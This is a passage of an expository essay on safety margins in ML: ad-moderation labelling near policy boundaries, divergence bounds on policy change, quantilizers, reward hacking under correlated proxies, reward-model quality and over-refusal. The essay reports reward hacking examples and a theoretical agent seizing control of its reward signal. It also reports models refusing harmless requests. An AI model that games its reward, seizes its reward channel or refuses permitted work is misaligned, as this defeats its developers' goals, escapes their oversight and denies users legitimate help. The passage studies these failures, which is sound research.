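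A user's complaint can replace that search, because the user has already found the pocket of harm. But users report only harm that they see and recognise, so someone who buys a convincing counterfeit may never complain.

Starting with a few random labels is not enough protection. Dasgupta describes data in four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the items. Ten random labels miss the second group about 60% of the time. If the learner then always requests the label of the item nearest its current threshold, it can keep sampling the third group forever while mislabelling all of the second. It ends up with 5% error, although a rule with 2.5% error exists. CAL and its successors avoid this error because they keep the rules that would label the second group differently. But they can keep only rules they started with, and a learner restricted to single thresholds has no rule that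 fits the medicine ads.

### Google's few hundred expert labels

Google has applied the idea of labelling near the line to unsafe ads. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a process that repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads a definition of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a large collection of ads. At first it has seen few or no examples.
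2. The system groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the system finds the ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the reviewers, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads.
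4. Policy experts label the pairs. A random part of their labels goes to training the model and the rest to testing it.

The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving. In the reported experiments, the model always stopped improving before it reached that level of agreement, after five or six rounds.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

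κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* illustrates the problem with two experts who flip coins instead of reading the examples. They agree half the time and have a kappa of 0. Chance agreement is even higher when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each flag a random 5% of ads agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is still 0.

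The experiments compared two small Gemini models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier and a harder task. Each model was trained once on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers and once on about 250 to 450 expert labels.

| Task | Model size | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
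| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's agreement with experts, measured by kappa, rose by 55 to 65%. On the easier task, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56. If the model and the experts each flagged 40% of the test ads, that would mean agreeing on about 79% of the ads, up from 69%. The smaller model gained almost nothing in agreement, though it matched its earlier score with a tiny fraction of the labels, and neither model came close to the experts. The smaller model may have been too small to learn the experts' distinctions, but two models from one family are not enough to establish how the benefit depends on size.

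The reduction in these experiments is between about 220-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title comes from larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no agreement scores. The expert labels also took more work than their number suggests, because pairs of experts rated the examples and the process needed another 150 to 250 examples for testing.

### Better examples or better labels

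Krause and Chang changed at least three things at once. The curated examples lay near the line, experts labelled them instead of crowd workers, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% in the crowd data. Separating these effects would require other comparisons, such as having experts label a few hundred random ads or having crowd workers label the confusing pairs, but the post reports neither.

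Label quality may well explain much of the improvement. The crowd labels had a kappa with the experts of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. These figures come from the curated ads, which are unusually confusing, so agreement was probably higher on ordinary ads. Still, if crowd workers consistently misunderstand a policy, training a model on more of their labels reinforces the misunderstanding. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably, although the harder task improved with labels at 0.78.

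Research on active learning in other fields also suggests that choosing which examples to label helps only modestly on its own. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved on random sampling by only 1 to 4% when labels were scarce. Creating altered copies of the labelled data and learning from unlabelled data improved results by up to 60%. Choosing examples is likely to matter more when violations are rare. Under 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so 400 random ads would include fewer than four on average, while a curated set of 400 contains about 160 violations.

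The test ads came from the same curated pairs as the training ads, so the kappas measure something close to regional correctness near the known line and give little evidence about average local correctness on ordinary traffic. A model trained on sets that are 40% violations might flag too many harmless ads when violations make up less than 1% of the ads it reviews, and the experiments don't test for this.

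The problem of the counterfeit medicines also affects this method, which looks for places where the model's two labels meet. If the model labels an entire isolated pocket benign, the pocket contains no pairs with opposite labels, so no expert ever sees it. Spreading the pairs more widely along the known line does not help, because the pocket isn't on that line.

### One review per cluster

An earlier Google system reduced reviews by checking one ad from each group of similar ads. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was applied to a policy on sexual content in image ads. A large language model reviewed the images but was too expensive to run on all of them. The system first selected suspicious images, using their similarity to known violations, the advertiser's record and the scores of cheaper models. It removed duplicates,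 grouped the remaining images and sent one from each group to the language model. It then copied each decision to similar images and used the results to select candidates for the next round.

The language model reviewed fewer than 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days, or under 0.1%. Copying the labels doubled the number of ads marked as violations. The whole system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy.

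All this assumes that the other images in a cluster deserve the same decision as the one reviewed. That is fairly safe for near-duplicates, and Qiao and colleagues copy a label to an incoming image only if it is a near-duplicate of a labeled one. The assumption gets weaker as clusters get broader. Dasgupta clustered 10,000 images of handwritten digits and found that, with 50 clusters, giving each image its cluster's most common label would mislabel 12% of them.

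A reviewer can't tell from one label whether a cluster is mixed. Dasgupta's method draws several random items from each cluster, estimates how uniform their labels are, and splits the mixed clusters. If the standard for uniformity is strict, these extra labels quickly cancel out the labels saved by clustering. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a large cluster are exceptions, a reviewer would have to check 59 random members and find that they all had the same label.

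Qiao and colleagues say that their system's success depends strongly on how it measures similarity, and that measures combining images and text worked better than those using one alone. The measure has to detect the differences that matter under the policy. For example, two photographs of the same pill bottle may look almost identical although one advertises a licensed pharmacy and the other a counterfeiter. Wallace and Dogra (2024) point out in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* that some advertisers exploit inconsistent decisions by submitting many similar ads in the hope that a few get through.

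Some harms depend on what the user searched for, so grouping ads alone can't identify them. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress", which is harmless in general but highly inappropriate when someone searches for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. For these harms, the boundary separates acceptable pairs of searches and ads from harmful ones.

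### What displayed ads leave out

Kumar and colleagues at Google built a classifier for such pairs and needed training data for it. The ads that users saw include few bad examples, because existing filters have already removed most of them. Communicate Online's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* quotes a Google executive who describes 99% as the company's benchmark for stopping bad ads before anyone sees them. At that rate, if advertisers submitted 10,000 bad ads, only 100 would reach users.

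A classifier trained only on displayed ads would learn from those 100, which are the bad ads the old filters handle worst. It might work well as an extra check behind the old filters. But if the company replaced the old filters with it, the classifier would also have to catch the other 9,900, and its training data would include none of them. The test results would not show this gap if the test data also came from displayed ads. The same selection affects any measure that counts only harm that got through, such as Pinterest's prevalence figures.

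Kumar and colleagues therefore sampled both displayed ads and ads that existing systems had rejected, and had human raters judge the pairs. They needed more offensive examples than this produced, so they built a network that linked ads with similar images or landing pages. Starting from known offensive ads, they spread the label "offensive" through the network and used the ads it reached to find borderline pairs. Raters labelled several thousand of these. A large Gemini model trained on human labels then labelled millions more to train a smaller, faster model. For the human-rated pairs, similarity decided only which examples people looked at, so a misleading similarity score wastes some of the raters' time, whereas in Qiao and colleagues' system it can put a wrong label on an ad.

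In a live trial, the smaller model cut the number of offensive pairs that users saw by more than 80% compared with the previous classifier, at the same rate of false positives. Another Gemini model judged which pairs were offensive. The smaller model also differed from the previous classifier in having more training data, a new design and labels from a large teacher model, so the trial does not show how much of the reduction came from including rejected ads.

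The deployed model still runs after other filters and blocks about one offer in 10,000. Kumar and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure of the earlier filters could overwhelm it. The mix of offers it receives in deployment depends on those filters, so its average error rate would change if the filters changed, even if advertisers and users behaved as before.

### When the policy changes

Every label records a decision under one version of a policy. When the policy changes, some labels become wrong, and the few hundred examples that located the old line may be in the wrong place to locate the new one. A small training set at least takes little work to replace, which Krause and Chang count among the benefits of their method.

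Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and change the material it is given. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system looks up relevant material and adds it to a language model's prompt. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies RAG to ad policies and reports that it lets Google enforce its policies against new patterns of violation within days, and that it memorises and generalises better than traditional models. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system that compares images with written descriptions that people have checked, so a policy can change without a large new set of labelled images.

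Retrieval suits local corrections. Adding an example of a new scam should change decisions about ads that resemble it and leave most others as they were. Someone still has to find the first example, so retrieval speeds up the response to a newly discovered type of harmful content but doesn't help discover it.

A more ambitious goal is a model that can read a new policy and apply it without any new examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images and 28 policies on topics such as nudity, violence and privacy. A medical site may allow an image that a family site must block. Similarly, nearly every image in the test was acceptable under some combinations of policies and forbidden under others, so a model could not succeed by learning which images look unsafe.

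They trained their own models partly on *boundary pairs*, in which the image stays the same and a change of policy reverses the correct answer. If s⁺ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image, and s⁻ is its score under the policy that allows it, training penalises

max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

The penalty is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the permissive one. These pairs resemble Google's nearest pairs with opposite labels, except that they differ in the policy rather than the ad.

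Song and colleagues then tested the models on 16 policies from the families used in training and on 12 held-out policies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are high only when a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The last column is a separate score for answering correctly on both sides of a reversal.

| | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Both sides right, held-out policies |
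|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion parameters | 85.6 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 | not reported |

PolicyShiftGuard was nearly as good as people on familiar policies but much worse than them on held-out ones. The held-out policies don't seem to have been harder, since people and Gemini both scored higher on them than on the familiar ones. PolicyShiftGuard had probably learned, in part, the particular lines in its training policies instead of learning to read whatever policy it received. Its two sizes scored almost the same on familiar policies but 19 points apart on held-out ones, so testing only on familiar policies would have hidden most of the larger model's advantage.

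Boundary pairs helped the larger model with new policies. Training on the pairs raised its F1 on those policies from 57.9 to 67.0, while its score on familiar policies fell by one point. The benefit depended on the pair penalty, which compares the two sides directly. When Song and colleagues trained the model on the boundary examples, its average F1 across both sets of policies rose from 72.9 to 76.9 with the penalty but fell to 59.2 without it.

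## How far behaviour can move before local knowledge fails

An ad classifier's inputs come from advertisers, whereas a training specification is applied to outputs from the model being trained, and each round of training changes those outputs. A controller's critical set changes with its policy for the same reason. Developers usually test a specification on outputs from a *reference policy*, the policy that training starts from. Whether the test results still apply after training depends on how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy.

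The simplest limit uses only a ratio. Let μ(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and π(y) the probability that the new policy does. Suppose that π(y) ≤ C μ(y) for every y, and let c(y) be the harm that y does, which is never negative. Then

Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ C Σ μ(y) c(y)

because each term on the left is at most C times the matching term on the right. If c(y) is 1 for every output that the specification misjudges and 0 otherwise, the same line limits the error rate.

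If the reference policy does harm in one response in 100,000, then with C = 10 the new policy does harm in at most one in 10,000. With C = 1,000 the limit is one in 100, and with C = 100,000 it is 100%, which rules out nothing. Using this bound requires knowing how often the reference policy does harm, but not which outputs are harmful. The drawback is that the new policy can never do anything the reference policy never does, because C times zero is zero.

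If the harm depends on a whole sequence of choices, C also has to hold for the sequence. A policy that doubles the probability of one option at each of ten steps makes the sequence of those ten options 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

### Picking at random from the best

A *quantilizer* is an agent designed around this ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea, which came from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. The agent takes a distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the agent never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the original distribution does, so C = 1/q.

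If a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the utility function mistakenly ranks a disastrous one first, the person picks the disaster 0.1% of the time and a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% picks it 1% of the time, and one that draws from the top 1% picks it 10% of the time. Taylor proved that no other strategy achieves more expected utility under the same limit on harm. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. Under that cap, the best an agent can do is raise the highest-ranked actions to the maximum and drop the rest.

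Carey examines when the guarantee is useful. If the utility function leaves out some costs, and these hidden costs average k under human behaviour, they average at most k/q under the quantilizer. If k is 2 points and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden cost can reach 20 points, so it has to gain more than 18 points of visible utility over the human average to be sure of doing better overall.

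This calculation leaves out hidden benefits. If half of the human actions carry a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the hidden effects cancel out on average. But a quantilizer that keeps the top half could keep exactly the harmful half. The ratio limits how much harm the quantilizer adds but not how much benefit it loses, and Carey shows that the guarantee fails when hidden benefits have no upper limit.

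In Carey's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learners gamed three simple tasks. One learner was rewarded for the forward lean of a simulated hopping robot, and it made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than these learners on all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopper task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Those two included pinball, the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are weak evidence against the theory, but they also provide little support for the method.

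MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that draws from the top 10% at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. The total damage is still at most ten times the original if each step does its own separate damage, but this limit no longer holds if the damage comes from the combination of steps.

### Which responses the data cover

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using these preferences. *Online* training first fits a reward model to the recorded preferences. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the scores while penalising departures from the reference policy. *Offline contrastive* training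 uses only the recorded pairs, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

The penalty uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, taken over responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the policies are identical. Song and colleagues define two kinds of coverage:

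- *Global coverage*: for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y, π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo.
- *Local coverage*: the same ratio is at most C_ε, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε.

Global coverage is a very strong condition. It must hold for every policy, including, for each possible response, the policy that always gives that response. The reference policy must therefore give every possible response with probability at least 1/C_glo. There are about 10^94 possible responses of twenty word-pieces, so C_glo must be at least about 10^94.

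Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive training needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and people like the first two equally. Training makes a small error and lowers both of their probabilities from 50% to 49%. This looks nearly perfect on the recorded data, but the remaining 2% goes to the third response, which isn't in the data. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence from the reference policy is now infinite.

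Online training catches this because the model would generate the third response and incur the penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, and β is the weight of the penalty, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, so local coverage is enough. If δ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order C_ε√δ online and C_glo√δ offline. The coverage coefficients C_ε and C_glo each multiply an error that developers can measure locally.

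### Small divergences and large ratios

That result depends heavily on the change in behaviour being local. Song and colleagues warn that a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a very large probability ratio on rare responses, up to about exp(ε / π(y|x)).

For example, suppose the reference policy gives a particular dangerous response once in a billion times, and the new policy gives it once in a thousand, a millionfold increase. At a billion requests a day, the response would go from appearing once a day to a million times a day. But it contributes only 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probability of all other responses brings the total down to 0.013. A coin that changes from 50% heads to 58% heads has the same KL divergence.

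A limit on KL divergence keeps the dangerous response fairly rare in this example, since a policy that gave it half the time would have a divergence of about 9.7. The limit therefore offers some protection against a harm that is tolerable at a rate of one in a thousand, but very little against a harm that is unacceptable even at that rate.

The divergences in real training are also much larger than 0.013. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the theoretical limit is 20, which would permit a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in 485 million tries. Song and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and compared a standard offline method with their own hybrid, which adds a KL penalty on newly generated responses. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the hybrid reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the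 comparison summaries from 44% to 50.5%. This supports their diagnosis of what goes wrong offline. But a divergence of 49 still means that the new model's summaries are typically around e^49, or 10^21, times as likely as under the reference policy, so a bound that multiplies a harm rate by C gives no assurance.

The summaries were still decent, so something other than the ratio must explain their quality. Song and colleagues offer the partial explanation that models share features between responses. If a model learns that two responses are good because of features they have in common, it can correctly favour a third response with those features even if the data never included it. The data then need to cover every relevant feature rather than every response, which is far easier, but the data may still lack the features that matter for harm.

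### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

*Reward hacking* means raising a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the designers' true goal, in ways that undermine or ignore that goal. Deployed agents also hack rewards, but the theory here concerns training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Optimisation then moves the system into behaviour where that correlation fails.

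Their main example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the roads with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. The trained cars learn to raise the average by blocking the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so nobody could tell from ordinary driving data that average speed would be a bad measure when the ramps were blocked.

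Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a), the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An r-correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount for states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

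They measure movement by the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

The χ² divergence equals the average of the ratio μ_π / μ_ref under the new policy, minus one. If the ratio never exceeds C, χ² is at most C − 1. Unlike KL divergence, χ² is highly sensitive to rare events. In the dangerous-response example, where KL was 0.013, χ² is about 1,000.

Now rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy can raise the proxy by raising either part, and only the first does any good. How much can it gain from the remainder? By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Whatever proxy gain is left over must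 have come from the true reward. This gives their Theorem 5.1:

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, J is a policy's average reward, and σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of R and R̃ under the reference policy. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits.

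Suppose a proxy has r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and training raises it by 0.6 standard deviations. That gain alone doesn't show whether the true reward has risen, because the guarantee also depends on χ². If χ² is 0.49, the true reward has risen by at least (0.6 − 0.42) / 0.8, or 0.225 standard deviations. At χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is zero. At χ² = 4, the theorem allows the true reward to have fallen by as much as 0.75 standard deviations.

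A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/r, because a policy can't raise the proxy by more than √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r. That is half of √χ² when r is 0.8, but only about 15% of it when r is 0.3.

The theorem is perhaps the strongest argument for relying on local knowledge in training. Designers need to know how well the proxy tracks the true goal only on behaviour that the reference policy already shows, and they can estimate this by having people judge a sample of that behaviour. The theorem then gives them a limit on how far to trust the proxy on other behaviour.

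### Does staying close work in practice?

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments and compared it with the usual KL penalty on individual actions. The table shows true rewards (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
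|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone failed badly and the occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy. In the glucose example, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions would be small here, but a penalty on occupancy measures the drift directly. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

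The pandemic result is less encouraging because the penalty prevented hacking but achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The table also reports every method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, and developers who don't know the true reward could not have chosen that weight.

In some tasks, there may be no suitable penalty weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one that hacks the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy first. With the χ² penalty and one way of choosing actions, a suitable weight existed in all ten training runs of one gridworld and in none of the runs of the other three. With another way of choosing actions,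 a suitable weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of the runs in the four gridworlds. In the runs with no suitable weight, any weight strong enough to reject the hack also rejected the real improvement.

This test is stricter than necessary, since a penalised learner might settle on a fourth policy that is better than the starting point without being the best possible. But it does identify a limit, because distance from the reference policy is informative only if good new behaviour is closer to that policy than bad new behaviour is, and nothing guarantees this.

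### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on the same definition but treats the problem as a game. The agent knows the proxy and the correlation r, and it chooses the policy that does best against an opponent that picks the worst true reward consistent with both.

The solution comes from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. In standard units, the true reward is r times the proxy plus an uncorrelated remainder. If the proxy gain is g, the true gain is at least

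r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² improves on Laidlaw and colleagues, who count all of the policy's movement away from the reference policy. Any increase in the proxy requires some of that movement, and the part that raises the proxy can't also shift the remainder.

| χ² (r = 0.8, proxy gain 0.6) | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
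|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −0.66 |

The new bound is tighter than the old one on both sides of zero, but both bounds reach zero at the same point. The new bound therefore estimates the worst case more accurately, but it doesn't let a policy move any further before losing its guarantee of improvement.

In experiments in the same five environments, the policies of Liu and colleagues had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method and were competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic environments, they also scored better on average, and varied less, across 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlation levels. Developers can also set r without knowing the true reward, because Liu and colleagues choose it by its effect on the worst-case reward, which can be calculated without that knowledge.

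Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, where an r-correlated reward can be arbitrarily bad. The penalty should have prevented this, but the method estimates the ratio μ_π / μ_ref with a second neural network, which had been trained too little to detect these visits. Training it for longer reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose environments the network detected no unvisited regions, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them. They also exclude any run that entered an unvisited region from their worst-case scores, and report the time spent there separately. The scores therefore measure performance only where the reference policy has been, which is where the theory was already strongest.

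### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A reward model's correlation with human judgement has to hold on the outputs it will actually score. Developers usually evaluate reward models by *accuracy*, the share of response pairs they rank correctly, on standard collections of pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured accuracy on such a collection and also on responses from the language model they were about to train. They trained five reward models with different mixtures of the two sources. Here are three of them, along with a perfectly accurate one that they built for comparison:

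| Training pairs from the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on its own outputs | Accuracy on the standard collection | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate by construction | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Someone choosing among the first three reward models by their score on the standard collection would pick the one trained on none of the policy's own outputs. On those outputs it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

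The perfectly accurate reward model also worked poorly for training, for a different reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training depends on the differences between them. *Reward variance* measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B half the time each, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.4 and −0.4. Another scores them 0.001 and −0.001, and gives high and low scores only to responses that the policy almost never gives. Both rank everything correctly, but the variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.000001 for the second, so the second provides a very weak training signal.

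Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. In this example, that makes the minimum time about 54 times as long for the second reward model. In their experiments, training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training directly on the true reward was slower than training on one of the proxies. The "true" reward was itself the score from a large reward model standing in for human judgement.

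Accuracy still matters. With enough training on an imperfect proxy, the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. In terms of the correlated-proxy theorem, less of the movement went into the remainder. An inaccurate reward model therefore uses up more of the limited distance over which there is reason to trust it, whereas a slow one takes more computing time.

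Reward variance and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs both depend on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that different language models learned best from different reward models, and a language model late in training is in effect a different model from the one it started as. A measurement taken before training therefore becomes less informative as the policy changes, so developers would need to keep collecting judgements on current outputs.

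### Rare disasters and unsafe references

All of these bounds limit averages. Suppose a traffic controller saves 99 drivers two minutes each and makes the hundredth wait two extra hours. The total commute falls by 78 minutes, so a guarantee that the average commute improves would hold. A tenfold limit on the rate of harm is reassuring for rude replies, but if the reference policy helps with a biological weapon once in a billion requests, the same limit allows it once in 100 million, or ten times a day at a billion requests a day.

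The bounds also assume that the reference policy is acceptably safe. If the reference policy does harm in 5% of cases, a policy that stays close to it can also do harm in 5% of cases. Developers of language models typically start from a model that has learned to imitate people, and this model may not be trustworthy even if the people it imitates are.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this can fail. An ideal imitator is uncertain about what people would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions no person would take. Suppose that after some unprecedented event, the imitator gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the people it imitates would switch to a simple plan for seizing control of the reward signal. An agent that adopts this plan permanently adds at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to its KL divergence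 from the imitator over its lifetime. Each step of the plan raises the probability the imitator gives to the next, so later steps add little to the divergence. By comparison, the summarising models of Song and colleagues moved by 27 to 69.

The agent in this example even satisfies the ratio bound, with C = 1,000. The bound is correct, but the reference policy had a one in a thousand chance of disaster, so the bound allows the agent a chance of up to 100%.

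Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL limit needed for safety loosens extremely slowly as data on human behaviour grow, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Their proof concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real network does. They also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for departing from Mixtral 8x7B, a model trained to predict text. The fine-tuned model exploited the predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic, and consider today's systems too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory predicts.

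## Refusals and safety filters near the line and on unfamiliar inputs

The bounds on training apply to behaviour near a region that someone has already checked, which for a chatbot is roughly the range of requests its developers trained and tested it on. Knowing the harm boundary only in that range is useful if the chatbot is accurate there, including on requests close to the boundary, and rarely receives other kinds of requests.

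A common mistake near the line is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request because it took the request for a harmful one. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a picture that pokes fun at a politician "while respecting their rights". Meta's Llama 2 7B answered that it could not create disrespectful content.

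### The same request in different words

A model that draws the harm boundary by meaning should treat two wordings of the same request alike. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from public test sets and generated five rewordings of each, for instance by making the tone more formal or a keyword harsher. They kept a rewording if software scored it as close enough to the original in meaning, different enough in its letters, and moderately risky. They sent the prompts to nine models and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

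For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and averaged a score over those five:

CI(r) = average of (0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast)

Drift measures how much the model's representations of the words differ between the two prompts. Probability shift measures the difference in the probability the model assigned to each word, and perplexity contrast measures the difference in how well it predicted each prompt as a whole. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

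| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500. About 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold, compared with two of Qwen's. A count of refusals alone would make the two models look equally good.

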